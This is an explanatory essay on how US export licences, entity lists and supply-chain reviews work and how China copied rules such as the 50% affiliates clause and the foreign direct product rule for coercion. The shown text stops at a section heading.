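# How Technology Controls Made for Safety Are Copied by Rival States and Used for Coercion

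## What export licences, entity lists and supply-chain reviews are

Technology controls are government restrictions on who may buy, sell or use a technology, and governments mostly justify them by safety or national security. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by firms already on it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). Ten days later China included a matching 50% clause in new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, 2025).

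Both rules belong to a small group of policy tools: export licences and entity lists, which control what leaves a country and who receives it, and supply-chain reviews, which control what comes in.

### Export licences

An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on most applications for goods that are not purely military. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides, and consults other ministries on sensitive cases. Most of the goods at issue are "dual-use", BIS's term for items that have both civil uses and uses in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. A typical example is a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or for uranium centrifuges.

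An export may need a licence because of the item, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. Governments publish lists that define controlled items by technical specification. The unified list that China brought into force in December 2024 has about 700 entries, according to a study of Chinese export controls for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues. Unlisted items can also need a licence. China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires exporters to apply for one if they know, or ought to know, that a product could endanger national security or help a terrorist or a weapons programme.

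MOFCOM then requires the applicant to submit declarations of the end user and end use, often signed by the final recipient, and a binding promise not to divert or alter the goods. Its officials may inspect both parties before deciding. A single licence covers one export to one buyer and lasts up to a year. An exporter with an established record and a working compliance system can get a general licence, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years.

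When an agency refuses a licence, the exporter loses the sale and the buyer must find another supplier or do without. An exporter that ships anyway risks a larger loss. Chinese fines can reach 20 times the value of the illegal deal, and in February 2026 the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials settled a case over unlicensed exports to China for $252 million. Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* ranks this as the second-largest settlement in the history of BIS. Delays can also harm exporters, even if the agency never refuses the application. In March 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, 56% of them reported average review times of more than 180 days, a third reported waits of more than 300 days, and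 54% had lost business through the delays.

Western governments built the export control system in the Cold War to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and coordinated it through a committee called CoCom. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the American statute of 1979 covered commercial goods that would add significantly to a potential adversary's military capability. It also allowed controls for foreign policy reasons and to keep scarce resources at home. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), the government may restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" and after weighing the effect on the American economy, but it may still do so to further US foreign policy "significantly", as well as to limit other countries' military potential. How much room the statute leaves for bargaining depends on how broadly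 the foreign policy purpose is read. CSIS reads the law narrowly, as confined to genuine security concerns and specific foreign policy aims such as human rights.

Supplier countries also came to use export licences to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they formed groups to coordinate this. Members agree on common lists and guidelines, which each country applies through its own licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does this for nuclear materials and technology, and its guidelines rule out transfers to facilities that are not under international inspection. Fifteen countries founded the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons. It now has 43 members, by Mariani's count, and covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for turning them into weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and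 dual-use goods such as electronics and telecommunications equipment.

A common list also appeals to exporters, who want foreign competitors to refuse the same buyers they must refuse. But agreement is slow. Wassenaar works by consensus, and CSIS reports that it takes three years on average to produce a new or revised control. Russia is a member and can block any proposal by itself. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), advised the US Congress that controls could not completely block proliferation but would make it harder.

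### Entity lists

An entity list is a government list of named firms or bodies that exporters may not supply, or may supply only with a licence. It restricts exports according to who would receive them, whereas ordinary licensing depends mainly on what a product can do. For some names on the American list, the licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, this includes everyday goods that could otherwise go to the same country without a licence.

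Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides which entities to add to or remove from the Entity List. The committee needs far less evidence than a criminal conviction would require. Under the bureau's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, it must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an entity has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A firm can be listed through no act of its own, for instance because its home government prevents American officials from checking how it uses imported goods.

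The legal duty falls on the listed firm's suppliers, not on the firm itself. They must apply for licences, which BIS will generally presume to deny. To get off the list, the firm writes to the committee's chair with its reasons, and the reply is the agency's final decision on the request. Until it is removed, the firm has to manage without the American goods, software and technology its entry covers.

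BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about bodies that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. Since August 2008, a broader rule has let the committee list bodies for any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). China has an equivalent "control list" of foreign importers and end users. It also uses an Unreliable Entity List to punish foreign companies for conduct such as cutting off supplies to Chinese firms for non-commercial reasons.

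### Supply-chain reviews

In a supply-chain review, a government examines whether a foreign product, supplier or investor endangers national security, and can ban it or set conditions. These reviews were originally concerned with compromised network equipment. A company that builds and maintains another country's telephone system can copy the traffic or cut it off, and its home government might order it to do so. Nobody can inspect every line of code in such equipment, so reviewers judge the supplier by who owns it and what its government could compel it to do. This makes a review more speculative than a licensing decision about a machine tool, whose capabilities engineers can measure.

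Which body carries out a review depends on what is entering the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee under the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies, and the president can block a purchase. The US telecommunications regulator keeps a list of suppliers, including the Chinese company Huawei, whose new network equipment it will not authorise. A review usually starts when a foreign company proposes an acquisition or plans to sell equipment. The company has to hand over information and may have to accept terms, such as storing data locally. If it refuses, it loses access to the market or has to sell what it already owns there.

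The sale of the video app TikTok became subject to both an American review and a Chinese export licence. The first Trump administration, fearing espionage and influence operations, demanded that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app to American investors. In August 2020 the Chinese authorities updated their catalogue of restricted technologies for the first time in twelve years and added artificial intelligence to it. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's algorithm. Under the arrangement of September 2025, Qiao-Franco and colleagues note, a new company with majority American ownership got the app, while ByteDance kept the algorithm and charges for its use. China also reviews deals. After the American company Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents, at the end of 2025, MOFCOM began investigating whether the purchase was legal, although Manus had already moved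 to Singapore.

### China's first export controls

Before the 1990s, China had little need for Western-style export licensing because state-owned companies handled nearly all of its foreign trade. The reforms of the 1980s broke up that monopoly. At the same time, other governments objected to Chinese sales of goods and know-how for weapons of mass destruction and wanted Beijing to adopt export rules.

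Qiao-Franco and colleagues trace a series of Chinese regulations on controlled chemicals (1995), nuclear exports (1997) and dual-use nuclear goods (1998). In 1996 China also promised not to export nuclear technology to facilities outside international safeguards, which in effect ended direct support for Pakistan's weapons programme. Rules on missiles and on biological agents followed in 2002, with the first detailed public control lists for those categories. Much of the content came from abroad. The nuclear regulations followed the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China harmonised its list of dual-use pathogens and equipment with that of the Australia Group, though it was not a member.

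In the 1990s Chinese officials applied export control rules through secret internal directives and seldom punished anyone. In the early 2000s American officials praised "vastly improved" Chinese law and procedure but still asked for firmer enforcement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in 2004, but the Australia Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime kept it out, citing its record on missiles and sensitive exports. The Chinese government saw the exclusion as discrimination.

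China first borrowed these controls at the request of other states, and by those states' standards it went fairly well. It also left China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) with licensing staff, end-user checks and an internal watch list of suspect foreign buyers. Very little of this system is specific to weapons.

### Denial, coercion and repurposing

Denial means withholding a technology so that the recipient does not have it. Coercion means withholding something, or threatening to, so that the target changes its conduct. Repurposing means using a control for an end other than the one that justified its adoption, as when a government adopts a control for denial and later uses it for coercion. The original purpose may well survive alongside the new one. Contributors to the volume by Qiao-Franco and colleagues disagree on how far it has survived in China. Haotian Qi of Peking University sees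 a real and lasting commitment to non-proliferation, with bargaining leverage added to it, while Qiao-Franco and Creemers find that non-proliferation has played no significant part in the newer rules.

Governments use the same forms and officials for denial and coercion, and cite national security for both. A better way to tell them apart is to check whether a control ends when the danger ends or when the target concedes something. US regulations allow for the first. The Bureau of Industry and Security may remove a firm from the Entity List once the firm has stopped the activity in question and is unlikely to resume it, or no longer poses a significant risk. CSIS maintains that US controls in general used to work this way, changing with the adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat, and "never" serving as bargaining chips.

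"Never" is probably too strong. Around President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, Washington moved China out of the most restricted category of the CoCom lists because it wanted a counterweight to Moscow. Chinese weapons had not become less dangerous, and the easing was part of a diplomatic overture. The test gives no clear answer in that case. It is also harder to apply when the danger lies in the target's own conduct. A firm that gets off a list by ending its supplies to a missile programme has both removed the danger and made a concession. In such cases, the test should be whether the concession is related to the danger. A tariff cut, for example, is unrelated, because it does not make a metal less useful to an arms manufacturer.

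China's Announcement No. 46, issued in 2024, has two main clauses. The first bans exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. The second bars in principle all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and orders stricter checks on graphite. China suspended the second clause for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with the United States, but kept the first in force. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade academy called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

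By the test, the second clause is an instrument of coercion, whatever its drafters intended. It lapsed because of a negotiation and can return at two months' notice if the negotiation fails. Nobody has suggested that the military value of antimony will change on 27 January. The first clause looks like denial, although Beijing could still bargain with it. The American 50% rule is also an instrument of coercion by this test. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it to close a loophole, then suspended it under the same truce. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027 without any finding that the loophole has closed. China has extended the pause on its own October 2025 controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*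 (2026).

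## Why a state copies its rival's controls

Diffusion occurs when one state's adoption of a policy makes another state more likely to adopt it. Most research on diffusion concerns policies that governments expected to bring investment or prestige, such as privatisation, tax cuts and independent central banks. Technology controls do not fit this pattern well, because the state that copies them has often been hurt by them.

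### Four routes

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, distinguish four ways policies spread between states: learning, competition, emulation, and coercion, meaning pressure from a stronger state. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides for itself on domestic grounds, so a researcher who claims diffusion has to show that domestic grounds alone cannot explain the decision. Two similar laws are not enough to show this, because governments may be responding separately to the same conditions. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare this to people opening umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain.

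Learning, in this sense, means that a government adopts a policy because it has seen the policy work elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, in which officials begin with a range of beliefs about what a policy does, and each new case shifts the range and usually narrows it. Officials may still reach the wrong conclusion, especially if they attend only to the most striking cases. Evidence of learning is that a policy succeeded abroad before the government adopted it. A state targeted by a rival's control is unusually well placed to see it succeed. In 2012 the United States cut the Chinese Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system for handling Iranian oil payments, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. According to Just Security's *Asia's Administrative Arms Race*, the first case alerted Beijing to its exposure, but only the second, which threatened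 a national industrial champion, prompted its bureaucracy to act.

In competition, a government adopts a policy to avoid losing ground to a competitor that already has it, as when it cuts taxes to attract mobile capital. Fear that the competitor's policy might work is enough reason to adopt it. Strategic rivals compete more for bargaining power than for investment, which stretches the original theory, but the evidence would look much the same. One state would respond quickly to the other's policy with a similar one, in the fields where they confront each other. China announced its 50% clause ten days after the American rule. Nobody could have known by then whether the American rule was a success, so the timing fits competition but not learning from results.

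Emulation means adopting a policy because respected states have it, whether or not it works. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) summarises a constructivist account in which the norms behind emulation come from expert communities and international organisations. Maggetti and Gilardi add that a policy's advocates have to justify it early on, but once it has spread, its opponents have to explain why their country should do without it. Signs of emulation would be appeals to international practice and borrowed provisions for which the copier has little use. There is some evidence of the first in China. Its 2024 dual-use list has five-character codes like those of the American and European lists, and a ministry spokesperson defended it as shorter than the lists of "other major countries", according to Qiao-Franco and colleagues. But matching codes are also easier for exporters to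 use, so they are weak evidence that Beijing wanted to look respectable.

To show that a state adopted controls under pressure, a researcher must identify the state that applied the pressure, show that it wanted the policy, and find the channel it used. China's controls of the 1990s meet these conditions. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros, 2005), which draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, found that Washington had made China's 1997 nuclear export rules a precondition for carrying out a dormant civil nuclear cooperation agreement. At a summit in 1998, China agreed to control ten more chemicals from the Australia Group's list, though it had criticised the group for years as a cartel. Pressure could also backfire. Beijing held back missile controls for years, tying them to its objections to American arms sales to Taiwan.

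Even then, pressure was only one reason China adopted controls. In 1996 it became public that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets to an institute in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Chinese officials told Medeiros that the affair had shown them how weak their internal controls were. Huang, a researcher associated with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also credits a growing international norm and China's concern for its reputation. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude pressure from diffusion altogether, because they count a policy's spread as diffusion only if no central actor coordinates it.

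The United States did not ask China to adopt a rule on foreign-made goods or a list of hostile American firms, so pressure cannot explain the controls China has adopted since 2020. Telling the other mechanisms apart is harder. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion and found that researchers used the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same mechanism. Most of those studies could compare many countries or cities, but an analyst studying one pair of rivals must rely on official statements and on the dates, wording and targets of the controls.

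### A law as a signal

Chinese officials can close a shop or hold up a shipment without a special statute, and had done so for years. In *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, Rao (2025), a Boston University law professor who conducted interviews for the study, argues that they then wrote laws to send a signal. A threat is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice, because a government that is bluffing has less reason to accept that sacrifice.

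Rao's shorter essay, *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare* (2025), compares passing a law with issuing a protest. Beijing had relied on protests when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and when it first imposed sanctions over Xinjiang and Hong Kong. A new law costs more, because the government has to set up and staff an administration and companies have to pay for compliance. Once a threat is written into law, the Chinese public is also more likely to expect the government to carry it out, so backing down becomes embarrassing. Foreign governments and firms therefore have reason to take a law more seriously than a protest.

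Retaliating at once is more expensive than passing a law that threatens it. In 2017, after South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, China shut down supermarkets belonging to the Korean company Lotte. The closures disrupted business and unsettled other foreign investors, whose money China wanted. A law lets Beijing announce that it is willing to retaliate and put off most of the economic cost until it does.

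Rao's third consideration is domestic politics. The party-state draws legitimacy from both nationalism and economic growth, which foreign restrictions bring into conflict. Nationalists want a strong response, but growth requires foreign companies to stay. A law satisfies some of the demand for action without driving those companies out. It also gives them a reason to comply less eagerly with American rules, since China might now penalize them for complying.

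This account fits several features of the laws and how China has used them. The laws contain nearly identical clauses on retaliation. The first sanctions fell on firms with little business in China, many of them American defence companies, which was a sensible way for China to show resolve while losing little. China also introduced its mineral controls in stages, starting with a few items, and its licensing officers can vary how much is exported and to which countries. Customs data show that after an initial collapse, rare earth exports recovered to some countries but not to others.

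That last feature is hard to reconcile with the theory. A signal of resolve is strongest when the sender cannot easily back down, and a licensing system that officials can tighten or relax at will commits them to very little. Rao's account therefore depends heavily on the expectations of the Chinese public, which are hard to observe and which the state can do much to manage. Exporters also pay much of the compliance cost, so the government does not bear the full expense of its own signal.

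The laws also did not deter much at first. China had its main statutes in place by mid-2021. According to CSIS, the United States added about 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Rao expects that when a signal fails, China will actually use the tools to keep its credibility. It did use them in 2025, when it began requiring export licences for rare earths in April and by June had a deal in which the United States lifted several new controls.

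Signalling explains why Beijing used legislation, but not fully why it copied American legislation. Qiao-Franco and Creemers suggest that mirroring the rules in detail shows that China intends to escalate in a balanced way, doing with rare earths what it believes the United States does with semiconductors. The target of a copied rule can easily recognise it and will find it awkward to condemn. The Diplomat's *China's New Economic Coercion Toolkit* says that Western reluctance to criticise legal mechanisms may have helped keep the response to China's early, mostly symbolic sanctions small.

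### Why some copies have force and others do not

A parliament can copy a statute in a few months, but not the market position that made the original effective. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that many economic networks grow unevenly, so that a few nodes have far more connections than the rest. In finance and information, several of those nodes are in the United States. The paper argues that a state can use such a network as a weapon only if it has effective jurisdiction over the central nodes, and domestic institutions and norms that let it use them.

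A state with jurisdiction over a network's central node and the institutions to exploit it can watch what passes through the node, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They test the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. American jurisdiction and institutions differed between the two cases, and the results fit their framework.

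A state that copies its rival's export control laws gains only the institutions for restricting trade. China's Export Control Law of 2020 gave the Ministry of Commerce the power to list foreign buyers and regulate re-exports, but China's hold on rare earths was older and came from its dominance of mining and processing. In January 2025 the ministry put 28 American defence vendors on its control list, which could do them little harm because they had few or no significant dealings in China. In April it required licences for seven rare earths. Exports of rare earth magnets to Japan and South Korea fell by more than 90% between March and May, according to Just Security. The ministry used the same body of law both times, but only in April did it restrict something that buyers could not easily get elsewhere.

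Vietnam, by contrast, has no comparable chokepoint in dual-use goods. In October 2025 it issued a decree setting up its first licensing system for them, which is closer to Western practice than its earlier controls. Just Security interprets the decree as an effort to show Washington that Vietnam can be a trusted supplier. So a state may copy a control that gives it no leverage if it hopes to please the state it copies.

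Chokepoints also weaken with use. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, argues that Chinese dominance in these materials comes from low prices, lax environmental standards and efficient supply chains, not from knowledge that others lack. If Beijing raises prices, it encourages competitors to enter the market. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from 90% in 2010 to 60% in 2023, a substantial but slow reduction that still left it vulnerable.

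### Would China have built these tools anyway?

Qiao-Franco and Creemers call China's export control lawmaking of the past decade "almost entirely a symptom" of tension with its rivals, chiefly the United States. In *The Shifting Landscape of U.S.-China Economic Relations*, Luck and Gray (2025) single out the American measures against Huawei as "arguably the primary impetus". In August 2020 the United States blacklisted 38 Huawei affiliates and widened the foreign direct product rule against the company. China's Ministry of Commerce warned that it would take "necessary measures", and two months later China passed the Export Control Law.

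Kumar, of the Takshashila Institution in India, thinks this overstates Washington's role. He traces the tools to the National Security Law of 2015, which replaced a narrower law of 1993. The 2015 law defines national security as the relative absence of danger to the regime, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, economic development and "other major interests", a definition that leaves out very little. Article 59 directs the state to set up security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies, network products and services, and major construction projects. Several later review systems draw their authority from it.

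China was also practising economic coercion long before it wrote most of these laws. The Diplomat describes about 20 years of trade restrictions, travel bans, fines, regulatory harassment and boycotts nominally led by the public, often aimed at companies with little connection to the dispute. Lotte is the clearest case. The alleged 2010 embargo on rare earth exports to Japan is a weaker example. Just Security treats it as fact, but Qiao-Franco and Creemers note that scholars still dispute whether exports fell at all, and that Beijing may have wanted to regulate labour and environmental standards in the industry.

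Kumar's other cases are more recent. China put duties of up to 80.5% on Australian barley, and higher ones on wine, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs obstructed Lithuanian goods, and by the end of the year Lithuania's exports to China had fallen by 91%. China was not responding to an American export control in either case.

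These cases establish a motive, but not that China would have written a foreign direct product rule. If anything, they suggest it was less likely to, since officials who could do so much damage with customs delays and anti-dumping duties had less need of a new statute. Kumar's argument and Luck and Gray's partly address different questions: why China coerces other states, and why its instruments took the form they did. An American control might have provoked a Chinese one, served as its model, or done both, and the dates help to distinguish these possibilities.

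| Type of control | United States | China | Copy or parallel invention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General export control statute | Export Control Reform Act, August 2018 | Export Control Law, October 2020 | Partly copied; China had its own reasons to consolidate |
| List of restricted buyers | Entity List, 1997; wider grounds, 2008 | Control list, in the 2020 law; first names, January 2025 | Copied |
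| List of firms to punish | Entity List, used against Huawei in 2019 | Unreliable Entity List, introduced in 2019; rules, September 2020 | Provoked by the American list, but a different design |
| Control of foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule, widened against Huawei in 2020 | Regulations in force December 2024; applied to rare earths, October 2025 | Copied |
| 50% rule | 29 September 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Copied |
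| Investment review | CFIUS; powers widened, August 2018 | Mandate in the 2015 law; current system, 2020 | American model, earlier Chinese motive |
| Review of network products | Executive order, May 2019 | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 | Parallel invention |

The last row is the best evidence for Kumar's side. Rao lists China's cybersecurity review among the borrowings because it resembles the American review of information and communications technology, but the Chinese legal requirement came first. Both governments worried about foreign equipment in their networks and concluded that officials should be able to keep it out. They were responding to the same problem, as in Maggetti and Gilardi's example of rain.

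It is less clear that American action prompted China's investment reviews. Rao finds that China's process closely mirrors that of CFIUS, an American committee much older than the present rivalry. China's mandate for such reviews dates from 2015. The act that widened CFIUS's powers came later; President Trump signed it in August 2018, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. China may well have borrowed the American design without being provoked, as it had before. Kumar notes that China's 2005 rules on foreign trade barriers mirror Section 301, the provision under which Washington retaliates against trade practices it considers unfair.

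The timing of the Export Control Law is weaker evidence for Luck and Gray's argument than it first appears. The measures against Huawei may have hurried the law through and toughened it, but they cannot have started it, because MOFCOM had published a first draft for comment in June 2017, before the trade war and the Huawei listing. Two months would also have been too short to draft a comprehensive statute. China's older rules were scattered across separate regulations, so some consolidation was likely anyway.

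For the more detailed provisions, the wording is the stronger evidence of copying. The Chinese rules use the American concepts of "deemed export" (giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country) and "re-export", as well as an end-user list that works much like the Entity List. CSIS describes the 2020 law as "modeled heavily on the U.S. system". The rules of October 2025 extend control to foreign goods with small amounts of Chinese content, to foreign goods made with Chinese technology, and to firms half owned by a listed one. Chinese drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all of these independently.

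Article 48 of the 2020 law is an important provision with no American model. It allows China to take countermeasures against a state that abuses export controls to endanger China's security or interests. The Diplomat calls this unique to China. The article supports the view that the drafters had American controls in mind, though here they were reacting to those controls rather than copying them.

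Official Chinese statements support both retaliation and long-term planning as explanations. In 2019, according to Just Security, Xi Jinping called for "legal weapons" to use "in the struggle against foreign powers", and in December 2024 Chinese officials presented new mineral restrictions as a response to American limits on chips. Yet in 2023 Xi described stronger law on foreign-related matters as "a long-term requirement" for national rejuvenation, which suggests that China would pursue it whatever the United States did. Neither kind of statement is strong evidence on its own, because governments have good reason to describe coercion as self-defence, and leaders routinely attach long-term purposes to measures they took in a hurry.

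The choice of targets is more revealing, because it shows what China uses the controls for. Many listings closely followed American moves, as when MOFCOM added dozens of American firms during the tariff escalation of spring 2025. Other actions arose from China's own disputes. It listed eight Taiwanese firms in July 2025 and investigated the American clothing company PVH for refusing cotton from Xinjiang. India had no part in the rare earth dispute, yet Kumar reports that Chinese authorities cleared the American and German subsidiaries of one global company while leaving its Indian subsidiaries waiting.

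The evidence suggests that China would probably have had a general export control law and security reviews of investment and network equipment even without an American campaign against its technology companies. It would also have continued to punish foreign firms for political offences. Its control of foreign-made goods and its 50% clause are much harder to imagine without American originals, and its Unreliable Entity List is hard to imagine without the listing of Huawei. This is a judgement, and the internal drafting records that might settle it are not public.

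Kumar thinks China's motive matters for policy. If China were only reacting to US controls, Washington could end the problem by withdrawing them, but that won't be enough if China has its own reasons. Even controls adopted in reaction can remain after their original cause is gone. Rao points out that the truce of November 2025 left China's legal framework in place. Two months later, in a dispute set off by the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, MOFCOM invoked the Export Control Law against Japan. It banned dual-use exports for military purposes and signalled stricter licensing of rare earths. According to CSIS, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell 43% in the first two months, and rare earth shipments fell 78%.

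## How export licensing came to reach foreign-made goods

An ordinary export licence applies when goods leave the country whose government issues it. An American company may need one to sell a controlled chip to Germany, but the licence does little to stop the German customer from building the chip into a machine for China, or from using American know-how to make its own chips. The United States therefore extended its rules to goods outside its territory. China later did the same, in wording so close to the American text that the two can be compared clause by clause.

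BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US export regulations, keeps American goods under those regulations wherever they are. Two further rules cover foreign-made goods. The de minimis rule applies to a foreign product because of the American parts in it, and the foreign direct product rule applies because of the American technology, software or equipment used to make it. A product that meets either test becomes "subject to" the regulations, but other provisions determine whether it needs a licence for a particular country, buyer or use.

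### The de minimis rule

For most destinations, a foreign-made product comes under US export rules once controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%.

The manufacturer has to calculate how much of its product's value comes from controlled American content. It counts only the American parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the product's destination. It then divides the market price of those parts, in the country where it makes the product, by the market price of the finished product.

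Suppose a German company puts a $200 American sensor into an instrument that sells for $1,000, and the sensor would need a licence for China or Iran but not for Brazil. If the instrument is going to Brazil, it has no controlled content. If it is going to China, its controlled content is 20%, which is under the limit, so this rule does not cover it. The share is also 20% for Iran, but the limit there is 10%, so US rules apply. The buyer's identity does not matter at this stage, because BIS leaves the Entity List out of the calculation.

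For some sensitive goods, US export rules set no minimum for American content. A foreign product with any American military content falls under the rules if it is going to a country under a US arms embargo. So do certain chip-making machines bound for China if they contain even one American integrated circuit of a listed type.

In *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, an essay translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the Beijing trade economist Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics traces the American claim of authority over foreign-made goods to the Export Control Act of 1949. For decades, any amount of controlled American content was enough to bring a foreign-made product under the rule. The 25% threshold dates from March 1987. The regulations in force in August 2026 set a zero threshold only for particular kinds of goods and kept the 25%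 threshold for other foreign products bound for China, so Cui's statement that the United States set a threshold of zero for China in October 2022 is too broad.

### The foreign direct product rule

American technology that a foreign company uses to design or produce something does not count as content under the de minimis rule. If a chip factory in Taiwan etched its wafers with a machine built from American technology but used no American parts in the chips, the chips would have no controlled content.

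The foreign direct product rule covers such chips. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. The rule also covers a factory's output if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is a direct product of American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One etching machine built with American technology can make everything it processes subject to US rules, regardless of the percentage of US content in the product.

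The Taiwanese company still has to check what the product is and where it is going, because each version of the rule covers only certain products, destinations or buyers. Cui dates the original version to 1959. According to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a law firm's client alert, that version covered few products because both the American input and the foreign product had to be under national security controls.

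The change came after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to the company, but foreign factories could still make chips to Huawei's designs with American software and machines. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, which announced a new rule in May 2020, presented this as a way of getting round the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a "footnote 1" to Huawei's entries on the list. A foreign product now came under US rules if its maker had used specified American technology and knew the product was destined for a footnote 1 company. BIS noted at the time that it already had this authority under the 2018 export control act, so it did not need a new law.

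BIS had changed a rule about dangerous products to target a particular customer, so the foreign product itself no longer had to be sensitive. An ordinary phone component could fall under the rule if Huawei had designed it and the factory used equipment the rule covered.

The May version covered items that Huawei had developed or produced, which left the company free to buy chips designed by others. In August the Commerce Department extended the rule to any product made with the specified technology that would go into equipment Huawei makes, buys or orders. It also extended the rule to any transaction in which a listed Huawei company takes part, even as an intermediary. The department wanted to restrict foreign chips as tightly as comparable American ones.

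BIS then reused the design, and by December 2024 its table listed twelve direct product rules, including separate ones for Russia and Belarus, Iran, supercomputers in China and advanced computing chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chip-making equipment. The later rules cover different technologies, products and buyers, but most, like the Huawei rule, depend on what the maker knows about the customer or destination.

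### China's legal groundwork

Chinese scholars had been studying American "long-arm jurisdiction" since the 1990s, when Congress passed laws penalising foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Cui recalls a large literature from those years. In October 2019 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster work on a legal framework for applying Chinese law abroad. Cui says a single such line in a party document usually leads to several national research projects.

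China took the first step with its Export Control Law of 2020. Article 44 makes organisations and individuals outside China liable if they break the law's export control provisions and endanger China's security or hinder its non-proliferation duties. A foreign manufacturer could not tell from this article which of its products the provisions covered. Article 1 also puts national security first. In the 1990s, Chinese export control had been mainly about non-proliferation, with national security second (Geopolitechs, 2024, *China's New Export Control Regulations*).

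Article 49 of China's dual-use regulations, issued in October 2024 and in force since that December, supplied the missing definitions. It names three kinds of goods that foreigners might transfer between countries outside China: foreign-made dual-use items containing specified Chinese items, those produced with specified Chinese technology, and specified Chinese items themselves. These correspond respectively to the American de minimis rule, the direct product rule, and the rule that American goods remain under US control wherever they are.

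The main difference is that the American rules bind foreign companies directly, whereas Article 49 says only that MOFCOM "may require" foreign operators to comply. A company can work out its obligations under the American rules by reading them. Article 49 directs operators to act with "reference to" the regulations, a term that Chinese drafting guidance reserves for matters a law does not directly cover. Geopolitechs concluded that these controls would fall somewhere between law and policy. Article 49 also sets no minimum content, so MOFCOM could choose any threshold or none.

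Geopolitechs thought this vagueness was deliberate. The American rules depend on technology that others find hard to match, while China's depend on its position in supply chains that other countries could eventually rebuild elsewhere. If using Chinese graphite could subject a battery made in Mexico to Chinese export controls, the battery maker would have a reason to buy graphite from another country. Customers would be less likely to leave over a rule that MOFCOM might not invoke than over one that applied every day, though the uncertainty could drive some away too.

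MOFCOM may have used the power before it published any detailed rule. In April 2025, South Korean media reported that Beijing had written to Korean manufacturers, including makers of transformers, batteries, displays, electric vehicles and medical devices, telling them not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths. Geopolitechs calls this the first use of China's direct product rule and compares the letters to the American practice of notifying companies individually. US regulations allow BIS to tell a particular company that its foreign-made goods need a licence. BIS can do this orally if it sends written notice within two working days.

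### Announcement No. 61 beside the American rules

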